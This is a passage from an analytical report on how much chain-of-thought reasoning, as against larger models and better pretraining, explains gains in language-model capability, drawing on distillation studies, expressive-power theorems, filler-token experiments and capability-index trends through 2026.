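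Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, isolated the effect of the long chains more carefully. A single large Qwen3 model answered the same questions with its reasoning mode off and on, and Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes learned from one set of answers or the other:

| Student's parameters | Open-ended mathematics: plain answers | With reasoning | General multiple choice: plain answers | With reasoning |
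|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

Training on reasoning answers raised the smallest model's score on open-ended general questions from 24.9% to 41.3%, but lowered its score on general multiple-choice questions and added little in mathematics. When the training data contained only mathematics problems, reasoning answers also lowered its score on open-ended mathematics, from 14.5% to 9.2%. Small models often wrote long chains that explored dead ends or restated the problem. From 3 billion parameters upwards, reasoning helped in both cases.

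The reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain ones, so training and running the reasoning models took more compute. At equal training compute, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as a smaller reasoning model. For example, a plain 7-billion-parameter model matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on open-ended mathematics with 1.6 times less training compute. The gap narrowed as models grew, and on open-ended tasks reasoning became competitive at around 7 billion parameters.

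This is one of the few direct comparisons between a bigger model and a longer chain of thought at equal compute, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of scale from that of reasoning training. The teacher had already gone through reasoning training when it generated both sets of answers, so even the plain students learned from a reasoning model. Boizard and colleagues also counted only the compute used to train and run the students. They left out Alibaba's pretraining of the base models, which takes more compute for larger models.

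## What written steps let a model do that an immediate answer does not

Boizard and colleagues trained a small model on long reasoning, and it slightly outscored a plain model nearly five times its size on open-ended mathematics. The transformer's design partly explains this result.

### One pass and many passes

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer text lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers. A model with 60 layers can do roughly 60 operations in a row before it has to produce a token.

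When a model writes out steps, each token becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. A hundred written tokens allow up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence. Later passes can also read results from earlier positions, but each layer can read only the results of the layer below it. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Each token carries little information, at most 17.6 bits for gpt-oss's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

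Suppose five cups stand in a row and a ball is under the second. Someone then swaps pairs of cups:

| Positions swapped | Where the ball is now |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |

A model that writes down the right-hand column needs only the previous position and the next swap to produce each number. To answer "5" immediately, it has to work out the combined effect of all six swaps in one pass.

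The network could do this faster by combining swaps in pairs instead of going through them one by one. The first two swaps together amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, as do the next two and the last two. The network could work out all three rearrangements at the same time and then combine them. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round of combining, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

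In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a similar task, in which each item in the list rearranges five objects. The models did well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions.

Worked steps also give a model more to learn from in training, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back as input. These models did better than those trained only on final answers, but on three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, they did much worse than models that could read the steps. The gap was largest for networks with few layers, as the explanation based on depth predicts. The researchers gave the models correct steps and measured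 how often they predicted every token of them, so the experiment did not test whether the models could write whole solutions themselves.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. The result for no steps comes from earlier work. Here $n$ is the length of the input:

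| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | What a fixed number of parallel rounds can do, such as adding up a list of numbers |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in $\mathrm{L}$ | What a computer can do with a tiny memory, enough for a few counters |
| About $n$ | All regular languages and some harder problems | What a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once, such as following the cups |
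| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathrm{P}$ | What an ordinary computer can do in a time that grows as a power of the input's length |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 10, so a handful of written tokens adds little. A model needs about as many written steps as there are swaps before it gains a clear new ability.

The rows for longer chains follow from a general result. If $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ stands for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t$ tokens, then

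$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

A transformer can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. A computer can in turn imitate that transformer on an input of length $n$ in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Transformers that can write a number of tokens polynomial in $n$ can therefore solve exactly the problems in $\mathrm{P}$, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

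Li and colleagues used a different method to reach a similar conclusion. They proved that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve anything that a circuit with $T$ logic gates can solve. In their proof, the model writes the output of one gate at a time. For a circuit that computes "B and not A", with A and B both true, the model first writes "false" for "not A", then uses that token and B to write "false" for the whole expression. Each token requires only one small operation, however deep the circuit is.

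They also give an intuitive reason why very short chains add so little. If every written token is a yes or a no, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a wide enough network could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one without writing anything. This is infeasible for a chain of 1,000 tokens, because the number of possible chains has 302 digits.

Written steps provably help models whose internal numbers have a fixed precision. Li and colleagues show that without steps, such models can't even determine whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones. With steps, a model can keep track by writing "odd" or "even" after each symbol. For models whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, the advantage depends on the conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve the cup problem for every length. *Transformers Provably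 Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes this conjecture as widely believed.

### What they leave open about real models

These theorems give stronger evidence about what transformers cannot compute than about what they can. The limits hold for every possible setting of the parameters, so training cannot overcome them, whereas the positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also require an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, and the construction by Li and colleagues may use a different transformer for each input length.

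These limits concern what happens as the input grows without end, so we can infer little from them about problems of a realistic size. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that real models have a fixed maximum length, such as 256,000 tokens. By combining swaps in pairs, a network could handle a list of 256,000 swaps in 18 rounds, which may well fit into the layers of a large model. If such a model loses track of the ball after ten swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, and it is more likely that the model never learned the parallel method in training.

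Other problems have no obvious shortcut of this kind. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With a starting number of 5 and a prime of 23, the sequence is 5, 2, 4, 16, 3, 9. Each number depends on the one before, and it is hard to see how to skip ahead. The researchers acknowledge that their version doesn't quite meet the conditions under which theorists believe the problem is hard. Still, their models had difficulty learning the task without written steps, while a single layer was enough when the model could write them.

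A network can also perform more operations in sequence without writing, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought with the same number of steps can. The theory therefore supports the claim that some problems need serial computation, but this computation does not have to be written, even though ordinary transformers do most of theirs by writing.

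### Which tasks benefit

If the explanation is right, steps should help most where each operation depends on the previous one. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), published just as the first reasoning models appeared, found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and immediate answers, collected from 110 conference papers. Steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, the average was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

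The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves. Writing out steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In the bakery problem, the plan is the expression 17 × 24 − 139, and carrying it out means getting 408 and then 269. Written steps mainly helped with carrying out the plan. A model that wrote the plan and passed it to a program did better still, so on many of these problems the chain of thought was doing calculations that a program does more accurately.

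The results fit the theory, with some exceptions. Writing out steps brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, even though answering them involves a clear sequence of steps. Sprague and colleagues also note that answers with written steps use more computation, so a fair comparison would give immediate answers the same amount, for example by generating several and combining them.

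These results are partly dated because the models wrote steps when a prompt told them to, while reasoning models have learned through training which steps lead to correct answers. In the DeepSeek results, R1 beat V3 by 12 points in law, where equals signs are rare. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found a similar difference when models compared research ideas and predicted which would succeed. Thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, while telling Llama 3.1, a non-reasoning model, to reason first lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. But on a second set of ideas, Llama did almost three times as well with reasoning, so the harm doesn't seem general.

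In conversation, thinking seems to make less difference. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) at first reported that reasoning models gave worse emotional support than ordinary chat models, by about two points, but it was comparing different models. When the researchers turned thinking on and off within the same model, in 11 cases, they found no effect and withdrew the claim that thinking does harm.

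The benefit of reasoning also depends on the form of the answer, at least for models that learn from reasoning. Boizard and colleagues varied the share of reasoning examples in the training data. Accuracy stopped rising at a share of about a quarter on general multiple-choice questions and about three quarters on multiple-choice mathematics. On open-ended mathematics, it was still rising when all the examples contained reasoning. A model given four options can sometimes recognise the right answer without working it out.

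More surprisingly, their 3-billion-parameter reasoning model also matched or nearly matched the plain 14-billion one on general open-ended tasks. Two of these three tests were reading comprehension, where Sprague and colleagues had found almost no benefit from reasoning steps. This is possibly because the small models learned from a teacher's complete answers, which may have been better when the teacher reasoned first. Some of the gain would then come from better training examples rather than from the steps a small model writes.

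### Carrying out a long list of instructions

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated models' ability to carry out a plan from their ability to make one. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a list of words. The dictionary supplied the numbers and the list specified which ones to add, so the model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan.

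The researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer immediately, none of the large non-reasoning models managed more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. R1, which has the same base model as V3, managed more than 100 by thinking first. Among the leading reasoning models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

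This is some of the clearest evidence that written steps help, but it does not support the theorems. Adding a list of numbers is a problem in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can be done in parallel. The six-word limit comes from what these models had learned, so better training could raise it, though a trillion parameters had not been enough.

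Size mattered more in a second version, in which the model got one word at a time, had to report the new total after each, and was told not to think between words. Among models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones kept the total correct for far longer, even though all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first word. The reported totals are a kind of written step, because the model can read the last total before adding the next number. The result therefore shows that scale helps a model use short steps reliably, but not that it removes the need for them.

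A small improvement in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but gives it an even chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake.

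In practice the models did worse than the formula predicts. By the 15th word, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. This was partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, models became less accurate on later words. The researchers judged each update separately, so an earlier wrong total should not have affected later scores. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were not, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reasoning training may explain this, but removing the earlier conversation also reduced the problem in non-reasoning models.

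Errors of this kind may explain a well-known negative result about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with V3, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. On easy puzzles the non-thinking models did as well or better. On harder ones thinking helped, and on the hardest both failed completely. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the right method, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete a 1,000-move solution without an error only 37% of the time. This accounts for some, though not necessarily all, of the failures on very long solutions.

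### Immediate answers have improved too

Models have also become better at answering without written steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt prompted the models to give only a number, and for Anthropic's models he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that a number had to follow.

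He avoided the usual tests because models seemed to have memorised them. Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of the problems from MATH and past AIME papers correctly, and its success didn't depend on how hard they were. On the new set, it did worse on harder problems, as one would expect from a model that is actually solving them. A second test consisted of arithmetic expressions that a program had generated at random, which makes memorisation very unlikely. A typical example is

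$$(77 - (-56)) - (-65 - (\lfloor (-35 \times 23) / 30 \rfloor \times (-68))),$$

where the brackets around the division mean rounding down. The answer is 2,034. The innermost multiplication has to come first, and four more operations depend on it, one after the other.

Greenblatt ran each test with and without filler, a meaningless stretch of text between the question and the answer:

| Model | Competition problems | With filler | Generated arithmetic | With filler |
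|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 31.8% |

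From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5, the odds of a correct immediate answer to a competition problem rose 6.7-fold. Allowing Opus 4.5 up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning raised its score from 45.2% to 90.6%, multiplying the odds by another 11.7. Both gains were substantial, but on these problems long reasoning raised the odds more than three years of progress in immediate answers did.

The improvement was also uneven. OpenAI's scores rose by only about four points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, while its models' pretraining loss barely changed. Anthropic's rose from 19.2% for Claude Opus 3, in early 2024, to 45.2% for Opus 4.5. This fits the view that immediate answers depend heavily on the base model and that pretraining did not stall everywhere. But GPT-5.2 scored six points higher than GPT-5.1 even though its loss was still close to GPT-4's, so training after pretraining can also improve immediate answers.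 These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the main evidence for 2026 is OpenAI's own finding that its models complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls.

When the problem text was repeated five times, Opus 4.5 immediately solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school contestant three to four minutes. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105), but it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. There are only eight, but finding them usually means going through several cases, which a model that answers immediately cannot write down.

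### Why meaningless text can help

Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeated dots, 300 words of placeholder Latin, and repeating the problem all worked about equally well. The gain from filler is surprising because a row of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022.

The wording of the prompt might have caused the difference in score, perhaps by suggesting that the question was hard. To check, Greenblatt announced the filler in the prompt but left it out. The score was 45.8%, almost the same as the baseline without filler, so the extra tokens caused the difference.

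Unlike written steps, filler doesn't carry any result back to the bottom layer, but it does give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. In the arithmetic example, the model could work out 77 − (−56) at one position while it does the multiplication at another. Repeating the problem may also help because a transformer can only look backwards. When it processes the opening words a second time, it can use the whole problem, including the question.

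On the competition problems, filler closed about an eighth of the gap between Opus 4.5's immediate answers and its answers with reasoning. Very long filler often made results worse. With Gemini 3 Pro, even a modest amount sharply reduced arithmetic accuracy, though repeating the problem raised it from 53.2% to 68.3%. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, since most of the competition problems involve some calculation.

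## Progress when pretraining is held fixed

Letting Claude Opus 4.5 think before answering doubled its score on Greenblatt's competition problems. But that comparison covers a single model, and companies change much more than thinking time between models. We can estimate what all the work after pretraining adds by comparing models whose base models predict text equally well.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

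Kaplan made several such comparisons in December 2026. The losses and scores on Anthropic's index come from reports on his article by 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The last column gives Epoch AI's public ECI scores as a check:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
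| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude "3.6" Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which combines the company's own benchmarks with public ones, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic tested Claude models in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up, which could favour Claude. But for these seven models the two indexes agree to within two points. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

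On the public index, o1 scores 13.9 points above GPT-4o, and o3 scores another 4.4 above o1. The effect of that 18.3-point total gain on a particular test score depends on the test's slope. A model that starts at 5% would reach 71% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, but only 19% on one with WeirdML's gentler slope.

GPT-4.5 gives another way to express these gains. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, after roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, and each further tenfold increase added another 10 points, matching o1 without reasoning training would take

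$$10^{15.5/10} \approx 35$$

times GPT-4o's compute, and matching o3 would take about 160 times. The public index gives 37 and 117. GPT-4.5 also had better post-training than GPT-4o, so compute alone probably bought fewer than 10 points and the real factors would be higher. The estimate for o3 extrapolates a long way from one pair of models, but the one for o1 falls between the factors of 25 and 80 that the same calculation gives for GPQA and AIME.

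According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. GPT-4o is close to what ordinary post-training produces from a base model with a loss of 0.90. The results of o1 and o3 show how much higher a model with the same loss can score.

### What else changed

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI added reasoning training and then increased it about tenfold. Both reasoning models, o1 and o3, also write far more than GPT-4o before they answer. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 135.8, achieving only half of the gain from GPT-4o to the full o1, which scored 142.7 three months later. None of these gains come from switching from immediate answers to written steps, because GPT-4o already writes short steps.

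The base models of GPT-4o and o3 may also differ, but the tiny difference in loss matters little by itself. At GPT-4.5's rate of 10 points for a 0.028 drop in loss, a drop of 0.002 would add less than one point.

A bigger problem is that one base model can gain more from reinforcement learning than another with the same loss. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a model pretrained on more mathematics might predict that code no better but gain more from training on mathematics problems. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's point that a developer can make the loss look worse without hurting the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Equal losses are therefore good evidence that better text prediction did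 not cause a gain, but weaker evidence that pretraining contributed nothing.

### OpenAI's flat years

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's. OpenAI's history between the two is therefore a long comparison at nearly constant loss. These gains come from Epoch AI's scores and release dates:

| Step | Time between releases | Gain in ECI | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 2.6 | 2 |
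| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 months | 13.9 | 23 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 months | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 8 months | 6.3 | 10 |

OpenAI's scores hardly moved before it began reasoning training. The first reasoning models scored much higher, and progress slowed again over the following year. We would expect this pattern if each gain needs several times as much reinforcement learning as the last. The individual rates of progress are rough, especially the first, because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130. Still, nearly all of the 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after OpenAI began reasoning training, and better prediction of code can explain hardly any of them.

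The loss fell steeply in 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, from September, an ECI of 166. After adjusting for a small revision of the index, OpenAI's models have gained about 16 points a year since GPT-5.2, up from 10 points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2. Better pretraining may therefore have restored the pace of progress as gains from reasoning training slowed.

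This may also help explain why METR found a break in OpenAI's losses but none in the capability indexes. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up in loss is 4 to 10 times. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2, a period that includes much of the jump, OpenAI gained about 13 points a year. An increase from 13 to 16 points a year is hard to see in noisy data. If the first reasoning models had not made up for flat pretraining, the change in 2026 would stand out more.

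### The Claude models

The three Sonnets show that a model can improve at fixed loss without reasoning training, though they differ by only 10.5 points on Anthropic's index. Claude "3.6", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has no extended thinking. It scores 2.9 points higher than the June version on Anthropic's index and 4.3 higher on the public one, which is 28% and 36% of the total gain from 3.5 to 3.7. Some of this improvement may come from the model writing out more of its working, but Anthropic must have improved other parts of post-training as well.

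The second step, from 3.6 to 3.7, added about 7.5 points on both indexes. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 57% to 91%, according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.6. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* describes the model as an upgrade with the option of o1-style reasoning, so thinking does not account for the whole step either. In an earlier version of the public index, Epoch AI lists 3.7's score with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. When Epoch AI and Ord tried to separate the effect of tokens from that of training, both assumed that 3.5 and 3.7 share a base model. The equal losses make that assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

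Anthropic's models from 2026 allow a similar comparison in a period when pretraining was improving quickly. 机器之心 gives these figures, which include three models that Anthropic has not released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
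| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The unreleased model from November scores 10.5 points higher than the one from August. Fable 5.2 has almost the same loss as the August model but scores 3.6 points higher, which suggests that improvements other than lower loss were worth about 3.6 points. The November model has a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and scores 6.9 points higher, though better post-training may account for some of that too. By this estimate, lower loss accounts for at most about two thirds of the 10.5-point gain.

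Loss seems to explain less of the difference between other pairs. Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points above Fable 5, although its loss is only 0.002 lower, and Opus 5.5 beats the unreleased model from August despite a higher loss. A model may also score low because Anthropic had not finished its post-training. So the two-thirds figure could easily be wrong, but the contrast with the Sonnets is probably real. From mid-2024 to early 2025 Anthropic's gains came without any change in loss, whereas in late 2026 higher scores mostly came with lower loss.

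These scores aren't comparable with the public ones because the two indexes have diverged. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on the public one.

### Nineteen open-weight models

Comparisons between pairs of models depend heavily on which pairs we pick. Ivanov instead used every reasoning model that had a public ECI score and a downloadable base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

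He measured how well each base model predicted web text, code and miscellaneous other text, using three datasets of each kind. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so none of them could have memorised it. He also corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula,

$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + c\,t,$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ the finished model's release date in years. The coefficient $b$ measures how much higher models with lower losses score. The coefficient $c$ measures how much higher later models score when their base models predict text equally well.

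Ivanov found that $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models have the same loss, but one became a reasoning model in January 2025 and the other in July 2026, the formula predicts that the later one will score about 10 points higher. On ARC-AGI, that would multiply its odds of success by nearly 9. The loss and the date together account for 90% of the variation in scores, though any reasonable measure of pretraining would explain much of it because the models differ so much in size.

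Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Restricting the data to a single company changed the result, but 52% was always within the margin of error.

The ratio divides a figure for all 19 models (6.9), including small ones that never held a record, by a figure for record-setters only (13.3). If the best developers improve their post-training faster than the rest, the share at the frontier is higher than 52%. The formula also assumes that a year of progress adds the same number of points to a strong base model as to a weak one. If reasoning training helps strong base models more, as Shen and colleagues found in chess, part of the gain comes from combining the two and can't be attributed to either alone.

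OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.2 provide a rough check on whether the result holds for closed models. Their scores rose about 10 points a year at nearly constant loss, slightly above the top of Ivanov's interval. Developers of open-weight models may have an advantage that OpenAI lacks, because they can train on answers from stronger closed models. That would raise their models' scores at a given loss even if the developers discovered nothing themselves.

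### Why the 52% is not all chain of thought

It would be a mistake to credit the 6.9 points a year to longer thinking. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the regression says nothing about the initial jump from short steps to long chains. It measures only how reasoning models improved afterwards. The release date in the formula stands for everything that got better over those 18 months apart from the loss, including:

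- longer chains of thought at the time of use
- more reinforcement learning, or better methods for it
- practice with tools and long programming tasks
- better example answers, often from stronger models
- tuning to well-known benchmarks
- changes to pretraining data that make a base model easier to train further but hardly affect its loss

Only the first of these works purely by having the model write more. Some of the others can shorten answers, as when o3 matched o1's scores with a third of the tokens. Others help models that have no thinking stage. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 kept the same base model and scored 4 points higher on the ECI, more than half the gain that Ivanov's formula gives for a year.

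The other 48% isn't a clean measure of pretraining either. A company with a better base model usually also has more money and better researchers for post-training, and the regression cannot separate the effects of the base model from those of the later work. For Pachocki's proposal, Ivanov cautiously concludes that if his result transfers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

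### Fourteen points a year against six

Arguments for reasoning models often start from Epoch AI's two trend lines, which rise by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. In the data from 1 September 2026, the first line is fitted to 13 record-setting models and the second to 10.

The two lines mostly cover different years. Epoch AI classifies every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except seven, such as o1 and R1, and every later model as reasoning. The lines overlap for less than six months. The reasoning trend therefore also includes any other improvements after early 2025, including the better pretraining of 2026.

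In September 2024 the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If non-reasoning models had continued at their old pace, the gap would have reached about 18 points by June 2026. Roughly a quarter of that gap comes from the initial jump and three quarters from the steeper slope. The jump is easier to attribute to reasoning training because it appeared with o1 while OpenAI's loss was flat. The slope is harder to attribute because it covers nearly two years in which companies changed almost everything.

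The average gain of 6 points a year also covers two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but the best score before it, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already 9.3 points above Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's true level may have been lower than its score, which would make the difference between the years smaller. Epoch AI's fitted line puts the frontier at 123 in March 2023, and with that starting point the second year's gain would still be about three times the first year's.

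So non-reasoning models were improving by 9 to 11 points a year when reasoning models appeared, and 14 is a modest acceleration by comparison. Some of this progress may have come indirectly from reasoning models. For example, V3 had learned from an early version of R1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months before o1-preview, and its loss was 0.279, lower than Claude 3 Opus's 0.295. Better pretraining probably contributed, at least at Anthropic.

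### Dating the acceleration

The acceleration appears to have begun before the first reasoning model, which is evidence against reasoning models having caused it. In an earlier analysis covering December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so all of it falls before the first reasoning model.

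This looks like a serious problem for the causal reading, but the method explains part of it. Epoch AI required the two line segments to meet at the break. If scores actually jump in September, a continuous line has to start climbing earlier to reach the new level in time. Epoch AI's newer analysis lets the lines jump, and we can calculate where they would meet if extended backwards. They are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so they cross

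$$\frac{4.7}{7.8} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September would therefore be enough to produce a spurious break in the spring. But the progress of non-reasoning models in 2024 would also pull the date forward, and that progress was real. With only 17 record-setting models, the data can't separate the two explanations.

The break itself isn't certain. Epoch AI refitted the trend lines to 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the version with a break scored better on the stricter of two statistical criteria about 80% of the time. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. That date fits reasoning models better, because it came just after the release of o1-preview.

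Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves, which don't assume a special event in 2024, predicted nearly as well.

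WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the result is evidence that neither better base models nor longer thinking alone explains the acceleration on other tests, because either should help on nearly any programming task. Training on particular kinds of problem would speed up progress on some tests and not on others. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

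The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. They also overlap, so they aren't fully independent evidence of a speedup. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check. It also notes that companies began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning, and reasoning tokens within the same few months. The trends alone don't show which of these mattered most.

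### One break at OpenAI, another at Anthropic

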